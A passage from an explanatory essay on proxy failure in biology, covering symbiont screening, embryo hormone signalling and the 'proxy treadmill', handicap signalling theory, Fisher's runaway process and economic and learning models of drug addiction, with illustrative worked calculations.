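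Ant occupancy of Central American acacias fits screening. In two species that provide plenty of food and housing, ants that protect the tree occupy at least 95 per cent of trees. In two species that provide much less, ants that give no protection occupy 40 to 60 per cent. When a tree provides plenty, the part with protective ants grows faster, so their colony grows and can kill its rivals. Archetti and colleagues treat this competition as the screening demand. For the squid, they propose letting bacteria evolve alongside hosts that make no toxic oxygen, to test whether dark strains would then colonise them.

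### Whether any of this is proxy failure

These cases meet some of contract theory's assumptions surprisingly well. Carbon, nitrogen and numbers of offspring are measurable, at least in principle, and the gains and losses are real even though the bacteria don't weigh them. Archetti and colleagues argue that natural selection replaces the rational choices of principal and agent and produces "natural contracts". This is reasonable when organisms with a better rule leave more offspring, but selection does not reliably favour a rule that mainly benefits an organism's neighbours.

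No one can enforce a bargain between species, either. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that trade between people often rests on binding contracts, whereas in other species the terms have to sustain themselves. Above all, there is no principal who can rewrite the rule. A plant can shut down a nodule when the soil is rich, but that response is part of the rule it inherited. If bacteria evolve a way around the rule, a plant cannot replace it during its lifetime the way the Department of Labor replaced its employment measure. Plants have to wait for a useful mutation, and bacteria reproduce much faster than they do.

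Most of this work is also about withheld effort rather than distorted proxies. A cheat, as Weyl and colleagues describe it, does less of the one thing the host needs. A legume that responds to nitrogen from a nodule uses a measure very close to what it needs, and the bacteria have no obvious way to raise that measure without supplying nitrogen. In the keystroke model's terms, the angle between *f* and *g* is almost zero. The research therefore shows that principal-agent reasoning can yield testable predictions about organisms, but it does not test the multitask model, the part that bears directly on proxy failure.

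Proxies matter more where hosts respond to something other than performance. Yoder and Tiffin (2017) note that selection against cheats should eliminate differences in quality between symbionts, yet such differences are common in nature. In their model, hosts respond to symbionts' signals as well as their contributions, so a host could still accept a poor partner with the right signal.

Yuccas come closest to a real case. Whether a yucca drops a flower depends on wounded ovules, a proxy for the number of larvae that will eat the seeds. Some yucca moths lay their eggs near the surface of the flower without wounding the ovules, so dropping damaged flowers does not limit them. It is unknown whether these moths evolved the habit because it avoids the plant's response, so this could be open rather than closed failure. Something else, perhaps dry air, may limit the damage. In one such species,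 the eggs survived significantly better when the air around them was made more humid, while keeping predators away made no difference.

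## Embryos that signal to the mother: proxies without a contract

A legume can respond to the nitrogen that a nodule supplies, which is very close to what the plant needs, but a pregnant mammal cannot observe whether an embryo will become healthy offspring. In some species, her body responds instead to a hormone that the embryo releases. McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, argue that this signal has gone through repeated rounds of proxy failure and repair. The theory that McCoy developed with John and others takes the idea of a "proxy treadmill" from this work.

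### A hormone as an entrance test

Pregnancy depends on progesterone, a hormone that maintains the lining of the womb. In the first weeks, the *corpus luteum*, which forms from the follicle that released the egg, makes progesterone in response to luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. But the amount of LH it needs rises steeply after ovulation. Two weeks later, the mother's own LH is no longer enough, progesterone falls, and the lining is shed in menstruation, along with any embryo in it.

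An embryo can prevent this by releasing enough *chorionic gonadotropin* (CG), which acts on the corpus luteum as LH does. By the seventh week the placenta makes enough progesterone on its own. In the terms of John and colleagues, the mother's body is the regulator, the embryo is the agent, a healthy child is the goal and the CG level is the proxy. McCoy and Haig cite estimates that at least 22 per cent of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70 per cent, die within a month of conception, though some of these deaths may be unrelated to CG.

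Mother and embryo both benefit when a healthy pregnancy continues, but their interests can differ when the embryo's survival is doubtful. *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy* explains that this is because they share only half of their genes. Suppose that losing the embryo would let the mother have another child with a 0.6 chance of surviving. She ends up with more surviving children if her body keeps only embryos whose chance is above 0.6. But a full sibling has only an even chance of carrying any given gene of the embryo's, so the chance that the replacement both survives and carries that gene is 0.3. Selection on embryos therefore favours holding on whenever their own chance of surviving is above 0.3, which conflicts with the mother's interests when that chance is between 0.3 and 0.6.

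### What the genes show and what is conjecture

CG is a modified copy of LH that evolved separately in the ancestors of monkeys and apes and in the ancestors of horses. An embryo can raise the concentration of a hormone in its mother's blood by making more of it or by making it last longer, and McCoy and Haig find signs of both. Humans have six copies of the gene for the distinctive part of CG in each set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while published figures for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. CG lasts longer because the molecule has an extra tail. Horses evolved a similar tail independently, and their bodies clear LH 5.7 times as fast as CG.

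These changes have large effects. When a hormone is produced at a constant rate, its concentration settles at a level proportional to its half-life, so lengthening the half-life from 25 minutes to 11 hours raises the concentration 26-fold. Neither change requires the embryo to be healthier.

The evidence for the mother's response comes from comparing species. The LH requirement rises steeply after ovulation only in groups of mammals whose embryos make CG, and in those species it is far above the ancestral level, as expected if mothers' bodies had become less responsive as embryos produced more CG.

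The order of events is inferred, since nobody can observe the steps. McCoy and Haig present the first step as a conjecture, in which early CG overrode whatever screening had existed before. Mothers then supposedly came to need more of the hormone, which made it a real test, because only a competent embryo can make a complex protein in quantity. Extra gene copies and the longer half-life made the test easier to pass, and the requirement rose again. The gene copies could also have spread for other reasons.

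Evidence from other pregnancy hormones is mixed. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* describes fetuses and placentas that release large amounts of growth-promoting hormones into the mother's blood, with little net effect because her tissues appear to counteract them. *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* reports that production of another signal, GDF15, seems to have risen more than a hundredfold in the lineage of Old World monkeys, apes and humans. But *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy* compared the activity of fetal signal genes and maternal receptor genes across species and found no general trend towards escalation. Some pairs changed in opposite directions, as predicted, but not convincingly after correction for the number of tests, and the small number of species made a real trend hard to detect. *Fetal manipulation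 of maternal metabolism*, a study of the gene *Igf2* in mice, notes that before its own experiments there was no direct evidence that placental hormones manipulate a mother's resources.

McCoy and Haig predict that where embryos make a mimic of a maternal hormone, the part of the mother's receptor that binds it should have evolved unusually fast. Testing this could help settle the matter.

### The proxy treadmill

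McCoy and Haig call this kind of history a *proxy treadmill*. Agents evolve or discover a cheaper way to produce the proxy (hacking), the regulator changes what it requires (counter-hacking), and the cycle starts again. John and colleagues list three signs of it:

- *Instability*: the arms race keeps the system from settling down.
- *Escalation*: agents produce more of the same proxy, and regulators require more of it.
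- *Elaboration*: the proxy changes its form, or regulators add new ones.

In pregnancy, the huge quantities of CG would be escalation, and the extra tail on the molecule would be elaboration.

McCoy and Haig illustrate the cycle with an imaginary bird whose females prefer red males, because only healthy males can make much red pigment. Some males then evolve feathers with a structure that makes them look 25 per cent redder. Females can raise their standard by 25 per cent or start judging how vigorously males dance as well. The taste for red may remain even if redness no longer indicates anything, because a female who ignored it would have dull sons whom other females reject. Princeton University faced a similar problem when it tried to stop grade inflation in 2004. Other universities did not follow, critics worried about how its graduates would fare with employers, and Princeton gave up in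 2014.

Similarly, a mother who keeps an embryo with weak hormone genes may have grandchildren who inherit those genes and fail the test in another woman's body.

Dance flies provide a real example. Males of one species prefer females with large abdomens, which would normally indicate well-developed eggs. Before joining a mating swarm, the females swallow air and inflate pouches on their abdomens, which completely hides how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size does indicate egg development. This difference suggests closed failure, in which a proxy lost its value because males selected on it.

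However, a treadmill does not necessarily destroy information permanently. Suppose an embryo's hormone level equals its quality, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and mothers keep embryos with a level above 0. A mutation unrelated to quality then adds 2 to the level.

| Share of embryos with the mutation | Share of the signal's variance due to quality | Share of embryos above the old threshold |
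|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 98% |

The signal is least informative halfway through the spread, when a high level may reflect either the embryo's quality or the mutation. Once every embryo has the mutation, the signal is as informative as before, but a mother's body has to require 2 more units to be equally selective, so the lasting effect is escalation. A biologist who measured the link between CG and quality today could find that CG is a good proxy, even if it had failed several times in the past.

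### Why the multitask model fits poorly

The multitask model can describe how an embryo benefits from shortcuts. Let the two activities be building a healthy body and producing extra hormone, with *f* = (1, 0) for the mother's goal and *g* = (1, 1) for the proxy. Then cos²θ, the share of the possible value that remains under the distorted measure, is 0.5. If new gene copies double what extra production adds to the signal, *g* becomes (1, 2), and both this share and the best incentive strength fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Mothers' declining response to each unit of CG looks very much like this drop in incentive strength.

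The resemblance is misleading, because nobody chose the mother's response. An employer picks *b* knowing how the typist will react, and can keep to it, whereas each mother inherits her physiology, and selection favours the mothers who do best with the embryos that exist at the time. No mechanism holds the requirement at a level that would discourage further escalation, so mothers are like a lender who cannot commit to under-using credit scores. The multitask model also takes *g* as given, but here the mutation changes *g*, which in turn alters selection on the mother's response.

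### When a signal stays informative

Signalling theory applies even when no principal designs the rule. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that education could reveal ability to employers even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to get than others did. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle*, which holds that signals such as the peacock's train are reliable because they burden the signaller. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that most biologists took as proof that Zahavi was right.

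The earlier embryo example shows what such models require. Suppose a healthy embryo has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the mother's body keeps it, and a weak one has a 0.4 chance. Since a replacement sibling is worth 0.3 to an embryo's genes, passing the test is worth 0.6 to the healthy embryo and 0.1 to the weak one. Suppose also that producing each unit of the hormone CG uses resources the embryo needs, lowering its chance of survival by 0.05. The weak embryo then gains from passing only if the test requires less than 2 units, while the healthy one gains at anything below 12. If the mother's body requires an amount between 2 and 12 units, only the healthy embryo benefits from producing enough to pass.

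In general, a required signal level *s* is informative if

*B*ᴸ/*c*ᴸ < *s* < *B*ᴴ/*c*ᴴ,

where *B* is the benefit of being accepted, *c* is the cost per unit of signal, and the letters L and H stand for low and high quality. The signal has to cost the low-quality sender more than it brings in, and the high-quality sender less.

Now suppose extra gene copies halve the cost per unit of hormone to 0.025 for both embryos. The limits rise to 4 units for the weak embryo and 24 for the healthy one. A requirement of 3 units used to exclude weak embryos, but now they can meet it. The mother's body can exclude them again by raising the requirement to just above 4. At the lowest level that excludes weak embryos, a healthy embryo makes twice as much hormone as before, at the same total cost of 0.1. So escalation can be extreme even when neither the information in the signal nor its total cost has changed.

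Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó have argued since 2020 that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, maintain that Grafen misread his own model. In that model, a low-quality male who produced a stronger signal would lose more through reduced survival than he would gain in matings. This keeps the signal honest, however much or little honest males lose by signalling. The inequality above supports their logic. If a healthy embryo lost nothing by producing CG and a weak one lost 0.1 per unit, a requirement just above 1 would keep the weak ones out, and no embryo would lose anything. If both kinds of embryo had the same gains and losses, no requirement could separate them, however large the losses.

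Számadó and colleagues also say that decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for handicaps, and that studies of the peacock's train and deer antlers failed to find the predicted costs. They advocate a rival theory based on trade-offs, and John and colleagues describe the question as still contested. Számadó and colleagues also object to models that subtract costs from benefits, as the example here does, because fitness is more like survival multiplied by reproduction. Grafen's model multiplies the two, and honesty in it still depends on how costs and benefits differ between good and bad signallers.

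A signal can also survive without being reliable. In a commentary on John and colleagues, Peter Nonacs gives the example of harmless animals that mimic the warning colours of poisonous ones. If a predator gains 1 from eating a harmless animal and loses 10 from attacking a poisonous one, it should avoid the colours even when they are a false proxy for poison nine times in ten, because the average attack loses 0.1.

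### Signals whose cost changes

The inequality takes the costs as fixed, but gene duplication and a longer half-life changed them. Harris (2024) argues in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* that this is why biologists reach such different conclusions. Classical models, and more recent ones such as that in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018), treat the cost of another unit of signal as a permanent property of the signal, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that agents will find ways to lower it.

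Harris compares how fast receivers change their preference, how fast senders invest more in the signal, and how fast the cost per unit falls.

- If preferences adapt fastest and costs fall slowest, receivers can abandon inflated signals, and costly signals can remain stable. This is the world of the handicap principle.
- If costs fall faster than investment rises, even costly signals eventually inflate, and the treadmill speeds up. Only signals that senders are unable to increase, or can increase only very slowly, remain stable.
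- If preferences change slowly, the treadmill slows down, but inflated signals last longer.

CG probably belongs with the second group, since the known changes in its genes reduced the resources needed for each unit of concentration. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the three speeds for CG. The scheme still improves on the verbal theory, which is only that proxies diverge unless something holds them back. It also separates two reasons why a signal might be impossible to fake. Making more of it may take too many resources, or the sender may be unable to control its level, whatever resources it uses. Researchers could test which is true by checking whether the limit on the signal depends on the resources needed to produce it.

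The geneticist Ronald Fisher described another way for signals to grow, now known as *Fisher's runaway process*. Females that prefer long tails tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring inherit genes for both the preference and the tail. When long-tailed males then have more offspring, they also spread the preference.

Suppose that peacocks' tails average 100 centimetres and that, given the females' present taste, the mating advantage of a longer tail would balance the danger from predators at 110. Each generation, the average tail grows by a tenth of the gap, which is 1 centimetre at first. If the linked genes for taste raise the balance point by half as much as the tail grows, the gap shrinks to 9.5, and tails and taste eventually settle at 120. If they raise it by one and a half times as much, the gap widens to 10.5, and both keep growing ever faster. In the breeder's equation,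 tails and taste settle if the genetic covariance between them is smaller than the genetic variance of the tail, and run away if it is larger. The calculation assumes that being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or fertility, and a real runaway would end when tails became too dangerous or useful genetic variation ran out.

Fisher's process can occur even if no male is hiding poor quality and the tail has never indicated health. John and colleagues therefore treat it as one special case of the treadmill. In their view, a treadmill requires only a conflict of interest between low-quality senders and choosy receivers, and the genes for signal and preference need not be linked.

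### Whose goal counts

The dispute with Nonacs over the peacock's tail is about whether a peahen's goal is attractive sons or healthy ones, and John and colleagues accept that either is a valid choice. The disagreement is sharper over newborn marsupials. A Virginia opossum may bear more young than she has teats, and the newborns must crawl to the pouch and latch on or die. One biologist counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed as the mother's proxy for quality, and the newborns' unusually strong forearms as overinvestment in passing the test. Nonacs replies that a newborn gains nothing from winning a teat if it then dies before breeding. Selection should therefore favor the best balance between winning the race and surviving afterwards, which is just what the mother needs and what her daughters will need when they become mothers.

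A calculation suggests that Nonacs is only partly right. Suppose an opossum has 18 newborns and 13 teats, and each newborn that gets a teat has a 0.8 chance of growing up. The litter then yields 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 adults. Now suppose a mutation gives half of the litter stronger forearms at the expense of other organs, which lowers their chance of growing up once they have a teat to 0.7. All nine of these newborns reach a teat and 6.3 of them grow up, compared with 5.2 if they had raced on equal terms. Their nine siblings share the remaining four teats, and 3.2 grow up. The mutation spreads, although the mother now raises 9.5 young instead of 10.4. When every newborn has strong forearms, none has an advantage in the race, and each mother raises 9.1.

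So the best balance for a newborn's genes is not the best balance for its mother. By Nonacs's argument, though, the mutation could not have started to spread if it had lowered later survival below about 0.58. John and colleagues also suggest that the need for strong forearms may be why no marsupials resemble whales or bats, but these numbers are not evidence for that speculation.

### Whether equilibrium models describe only the end state

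John and colleagues object to the existing mathematics in general because economists and ecologists mostly study equilibria, where any gap between proxy and goal has already reached its final size. If new hacks keep arriving, a real system may spend little time in equilibrium. They therefore suggest that proxy failure may be best understood as happening out of equilibrium.

This criticism of the keystroke model and of Grafen's is fair, but it overlooks how much an equilibrium model can contribute to a theory of change. In the CG example, the inequality gives the old and new requirements, and the test fails during the time between them. If a mutation that makes the hormone easier to produce spreads every 100,000 years, and the mothers' requirement takes 20,000 years to catch up, the test works poorly for a fifth of the time. These figures are invented, and someone would have to measure how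 often such mutations spread and how long the requirement takes to catch up.

Other models do track how a system changes over time. The breeder's equation gives the change in each generation. Harris builds on an earlier model, developed with two co-authors, that tracks the inflation of signals over time. *The evolution of postpairing male mate choice*, by Lyu, Servedio and colleagues, models birds whose males care more for the young of females they prefer. Genes for male choosiness and female signalling can both spread permanently through the population, or rise and fall in endless cycles that the mathematics describes without difficulty. The outcome depends on how much choosy males gain from matings outside the pair. Contract theory also has models in which a principal learns from agents' past responses. In a simple one, the lender re-fits its formula after each round of gaming, and the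 weight it gives the credit score swings up and down before settling.

These models can therefore represent instability and escalation, but none yet combines changing preferences, changing investment and falling costs in the way Harris thinks a full model of the treadmill should. They also explain little about elaboration. A modeller can include a dance as well as red feathers, or a longer half-life as well as extra gene copies, but only by putting them into the equations at the start. The modeller can then calculate how quickly each would spread, but cannot predict which new signal or shortcut will appear next, just as the officials who revised their measures for job-training centres could not foresee how staff would respond.

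## Addictive drugs and dopamine: a proxy inside the brain

In John and colleagues' account of drug addiction, the regulator and the agents are inside a single brain, unlike an embryo and its mother, which are separate organisms whose interests can conflict. The shortcut to the proxy is a chemical from outside the brain.

### Dopamine as a stand-in for value

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells release to influence one another. It has more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, despite its reputation as the brain's pleasure chemical. John and colleagues treat dopamine as a proxy for value, meaning how much an action or object is worth pursuing.

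In their account, the goal is the person's fitness or wellbeing. The regulator is a brain circuit that links the basal ganglia, thalamus and prefrontal cortex and prioritises some behaviours over others. The agents are neural representations, patterns of activity that stand for possible actions, such as making lunch or smoking a cigarette. They compete for limited energy, attention and time. When an action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections, or *synapses*, behind its representation, and the person becomes more likely to repeat the action. The strength of these synapses, their *weight*, comes to reflect the action's average value.

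Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so taking the drug strengthens the brain's representation of drug-taking, whether or not the drug does the person any good. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so users need larger doses and other activities lose their appeal. Most people still limit their drug use, which John and colleagues attribute to conscious self-control and to legal and social constraints.

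The first dose looks more like open failure than closed failure, because the drug would distort the dopamine signal even if nothing in the brain responded to that signal. The failure becomes closed when learning leads the person to take more. If drugs cause one in ten of a person's dopamine bursts at first and five in ten a year later, dopamine has become a worse guide to value because the brain reinforced whatever produced it.

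John and colleagues believe they are the first to describe addiction as proxy failure, though the underlying neuroscience was already well established. The new description doesn't predict who will become addicted, or how fast. John and colleagues also suggest that the description supports looking at social conditions rather than treating addiction mainly as a brain disease, but an account of synapses seems compatible with either view.

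### Evolution as the principal

Economists had already applied incentive theory within the person, by treating evolution as the principal and feelings as the agent's reward. Evolution is a principal only metaphorically, but people whose feelings led them to leave more descendants passed those feelings on, so human feelings should resemble the ones a designer would have chosen for our ancestors' environment.

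In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people enjoy food and sex when only descendants count in evolution. In their model, a person can accept or reject an option, such as eating something. Success, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce, gives a utility of 1, and accepting itself gives a utility of *y*. The person thinks accepting changes the chance of success by *p*, but the actual change is *t* on average. The person accepts whenever *y* + *p* is above zero. The best *y* makes *t* equal to zero when the person is undecided (*y* + *p* = 0).

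If people judged their chances correctly, the best *y* would be zero, and they would eat only because they understood that food kept them alive. Pleasure in eating is useful because it corrects for their mistakes. Mutations can easily make people like sex a little more, but could hardly build in the knowledge that a random encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth. In the model, someone who processes information imperfectly almost always does better with feelings about actions as well as results, which supports John and colleagues' first proposition, that regulators typically use proxies.

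If *t* = 0.1 + 0.5*p*, the best *y* is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the person eats unless convinced that eating lowers the chance of success by more than 0.2. If the person's beliefs are a poorer guide, with *t* = 0.1 + 0.1*p*, the best *y* is 1, and no belief can outweigh it. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can go without blinking for long.

The model predicts overeating if the environment changes faster than the pleasure does. If plentiful food changes the relation to *t* = −0.1 + 0.5*p*, people should eat only when *p* is above 0.2, but their inherited pleasure of 0.2 makes them eat whenever *p* is above −0.2.

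Samuelson and Swinkels think that temptation was useful to our ancestors and that such a mismatch does not fully explain it. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular hunt but poor information about the chance of a famine next year. The hunter's beliefs should therefore influence the decision to hunt more than the decision to eat an available steak. Evolution can achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave the steak uneaten. This would explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry, and why they sometimes put them away. A former smoker may avoid bars for the same reason.

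These everyday observations fit the model but do not test it. A test would be hard to design, because the best *y* depends on the mistakes people make when they are nearly undecided, which can differ from the mistakes they make on average.

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument. A 2005 draft by Rayo and Becker uses the example of a hunter-gatherer who decides how to look for fruit and whose happiness then depends on how much turns up. Happiness must lie between two limits, say 0 and 1, and the hunter-gatherer cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness is too similar.

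Suppose one tree yields 50 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 52. Both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the trees differ by 0.02 in expected happiness. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 51 pieces, the better tree gives a 58 per cent chance of happiness and the other a 42 per cent chance, so the difference in expected happiness is 0.16.

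Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best design. When the person can perceive very small differences, the jump should come at the average yield of the best available choice. This point moves as circumstances change. If good conditions tend to last, yesterday's harvest shows what is possible today, so people get used to what they have. If neighbours share the same conditions, their harvests also show what is possible, so people compare themselves with their neighbours.

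The jump is like a bonus for reaching a target, and Rayo and Becker take their statistics from the theory of such bonuses. But an employer needs the bonus because the worker dislikes effort, whereas their hunter-gatherer is willing to make the best choice and may fail to recognise it.

The model predicts that people keep wanting more, because a lasting improvement makes them happy only for a while. Rayo and Becker keep the environment fixed at the ancestral one, so the model contains no drugs, but one is easy to add. Even the best natural choice brings happiness only half the time, because the yield falls below its average the other half. A drug that set happiness to 1 every time would therefore bring happiness more often than any natural option. If the drug instead imitated a large harvest, the threshold for happiness would rise after each dose, and the user would need more and more.

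Rayo and Becker note that their model fits surveys in which income beyond basic needs affects happiness mainly through social position. Researchers already knew about this pattern, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. A more unusual prediction is that people should mind a rich neighbour less if the neighbour has always been rich. Surveys that follow the same people for years could test this.

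### Brain systems with private information

Another group of models puts both the principal and the agents inside the brain. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) describes two brain systems with different information and time horizons. In their 2005 version, the principal is the prefrontal cortex, which takes the future into account, and the agent is a short-sighted system that responds only to present enjoyment and effort. Only the agent has information about how enjoyable consumption would be today. The principal can restrict what the agent does, but it can't base the restriction on information it lacks.

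If the short-sighted system could consume more today without giving anything up, it would always take as much as possible. The best rule therefore links consumption to work, which the 2006 working paper puts as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The extra work is worthwhile only when today's enjoyment is high, so the rule is a form of screening, like the bobtail squid's requirement that its bacteria glow.

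If the short-sighted system instead exaggerates how good consumption would be, the best rule is a cap. Suppose the ideal number of drinks each evening is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, the short-sighted system always aims for one more than the ideal, and the loss is the square of the error. With no rule, the loss is 1 every evening. A fixed ration of 2 drinks gives an average loss of 1.33, because the ration stays the same while the ideal varies. A cap of 3 gives an average loss of 0.67, the lowest of any cap. *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, by Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, also derives caps, but on the resources each brain system receives when a person does several tasks at once.

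These models therefore predict moderate overconsumption. In the example, the person has one drink too many on quiet evenings but never more than 3. Explaining addiction would require a reason why the cap fails. *Value computation and modulation* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2021) may provide one. In this later model, one brain system values food by its taste, and another can adjust that value, but adjusting it takes effort. If it took more effort, self-control would presumably weaken.

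In 2005, Brocas and Carrillo cited evidence that short-sighted and far-sighted brain systems conflict and that parts of the brain have limited access to each other's information. They said there was "no evidence yet" for two of their modelling choices: the hierarchy, and the idea that the short-sighted system holds the private information. The 2006 working paper offers testable implications that appear to be untested. Observing that people follow rules such as "two drinks at most" would not be enough to confirm the model, because someone with no conflict between brain systems might adopt the same rule to save money.

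### Redish's learning model

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, explains addiction using temporal-difference learning, without a principal or private information. In this machine-learning method, a learner gradually works out how much reward to expect in each situation by comparing what happens with what it expected. The difference is the *prediction error*, δ. According to an influential theory, bursts of dopamine carry this error signal in the brain.

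In the simplest case, where an action leads to an immediate reward *R* and nothing else, the equations are

δ = *R* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × δ,

where *V* is the learned value of the action and 0.1 is the learning rate. With a reward of 1, the first error is 1 and *V* rises to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, and *V* rises to 0.19. Eventually *V* reaches 1, the error is zero and learning stops.

Redish assumes that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, *D*, that no amount of learning can cancel:

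δ = the larger of (*R* − *V* + *D*) and *D*.

The error can no longer fall below *D*. If *D* is 1, each dose raises *V* by at least 0.1, however high *V* already is.

| Number of experiences | Natural reward of 1 | Drug surge of 1, no natural reward | Natural reward of 1 plus a surge of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100 | 3.41 |

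The last column uses the reward and surge from Redish's simulations. The drug's value first approaches 1, much like the value of any other pleasant thing, and then rises by only 0.0025 per dose. After 436 doses it passes 2, and the user becomes more likely to choose the drug than a natural reward twice as large. Addiction could plausibly develop this way, with people first using the drug because they enjoy it and becoming compulsive much later.

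All of this assumes that learning cannot cancel the surge. If it could, a surge of 1 would act like a natural reward of 1, and its value would also stop at 1.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in a real brain. One way to limit the growth is to have all rewards and surges lose 1 per cent of their effect with each dose. In the table's example of a surge without a natural reward, *V* then levels off at about 10. Natural rewards lose their effect too, which fits the loss of interest in other activities that John and colleagues describe.

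The model predicts that a fixed price matters less as the drug's value grows, so experienced users should respond less than new users to price rises and to payments for staying off the drug. It also predicts that dopamine should rise twice in experienced users, at a cue that announces the drug and again when the drug arrives. With a natural reward, the second rise disappears once the cue fully predicts the reward. Redish cites an experiment in which rats had learned to associate a sound and a light with cocaine, and both the cue and the cocaine raised their dopamine. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically in any case, so this result does not show that the brain keeps learning from the surge.

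### Blocking and the current state of dopamine theory

*Blocking* provides a better test. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light is then added to the tone before the same food, the animal usually learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error left to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, the animal should keep learning about the light when cocaine is the reward. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine.

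In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that blocking does occur with cocaine in rats. Rats that already associated one stimulus with cocaine learned less about an added stimulus than rats without this earlier training. A single experiment can't rule out a permanent prediction error with other drugs or doses, but it counts against the assumption that makes values in Redish's model grow without limit.

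The result is much weaker evidence against the claim that drugs corrupt a proxy. Suppose a dose acts on the synapses like a natural reward of 3 but does the person 1 unit of harm. Its learned value settles at 3, the prediction error falls to zero, and blocking occurs as usual. The person still prefers the drug to a natural reward of 2. Learning works normally here, but the proxy fails because the signal registers a harmful dose as a reward.

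The theory that dopamine carries a prediction error is still influential, though neuroscientists disagree about how much it explains. In a rival theory, dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to its likely cause. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found that a prediction-error model fitted dopamine signals in mice better than the rival theory, as long as the model also represented the time between trials. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found that another kind of dopamine signal, in one part of the mouse brain, reinforces repeating an action regardless of its value. Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, report that mice learn more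 from each reward when rewards are further apart.

These findings complicate the idea of dopamine as a single proxy for value. If some dopamine signals reinforce repetition alone, a drug habit could grow stronger without the brain overvaluing the drug. If learning depends on the time between rewards, the table above is also too simple, because it assumes a fixed learning rate per dose.

### Where the contract assumptions break

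The agents in contract theory have preferences, dislike effort and can turn down a job. None of this is true of a synaptic weight, so applying the theory to the brain changes its predictions as well as its vocabulary.

In the keystroke model, the typist responds only to the current bonus, so a year of working under that bonus doesn't change how the typist behaves. In Redish's model, a person's response also depends on past doses, so someone who has taken a drug a thousand times will behave differently from someone who has taken it ten times, even at the same price.

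The typist also stops when another keystroke is no longer worth the effort. Increasing effort does not halt a synapse's growth in the same way, so learning or brain chemistry has to limit it. The typist's option to refuse has no counterpart either, because the harm from a drug falls on the whole person, who in John and colleagues' scheme is neither the regulator nor an agent.

Effort substitution does have a counterpart in Redish's model, where people choose each action in proportion to its value. If a drug and a natural reward both have a value of 1, a person chooses each half the time. If the drug's value rises to 10, the person chooses the natural reward only one time in eleven, even though its value hasn't changed.

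Evolution is also a poor principal in this case. Rayo and Becker's metaphorical principal knows how choices lead to results in the ancestral environment and picks the best feelings for that environment, which did not include purified cocaine. The official in Hanoi likewise did not anticipate rat breeding, but could cancel the bounty. Selection has had little time to change how the brain learns since chemists isolated cocaine around 1860, roughly seven human generations ago, even if addiction reliably reduced the number of surviving children.

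Strategic behaviour does occur outside the brain, among sellers. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that modern firms produce super-addictive goods that exploit the dopamine system. Unlike a drug, a firm can test many recipes and keep the one that customers find hardest to give up. Contract theory fits the firm reasonably well, because the firm earns money from what people consume, however little good the product does them. Sacco wants economists to rebuild their theory of choice around the way bodies regulate themselves. John and colleagues welcomed the idea but noted that neither they nor Sacco had explained in much detail how to prevent the harm.

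### Rational addiction

In the theory of *rational addiction*, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, drug users maximise their own utility over time, so addiction involves no failure. They remain addicted because the pain of quitting comes soon and the benefits come later, when they count for less. Suppose a drug gives 10 units of pleasure now and causes 15 units of harm in ten years. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year values that harm at only 9.2 today, so taking the drug is the better choice by that person's own standard.

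As John and colleagues point out, this approach rules out proxy failure by assumption. Becker and Murphy infer what people want from what they do, so an addict who takes a drug must prefer taking it. In the keystroke model's terms, they set *f* equal to *g*, so the angle between goal and proxy is zero whatever the drug does to the brain. Detecting proxy failure requires evidence about the goal other than those choices, such as the user's health or a lasting wish to quit. Some economists distrust such evidence because experts could use it to overrule people's decisions.

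The theory can still be wrong about behaviour. According to Redish, it predicts that demand for drugs responds to price about as much as demand for natural rewards does, whereas the learning model predicts a weaker response that declines with use. The theory also assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments show that humans and other animals discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to rewards that come soon.

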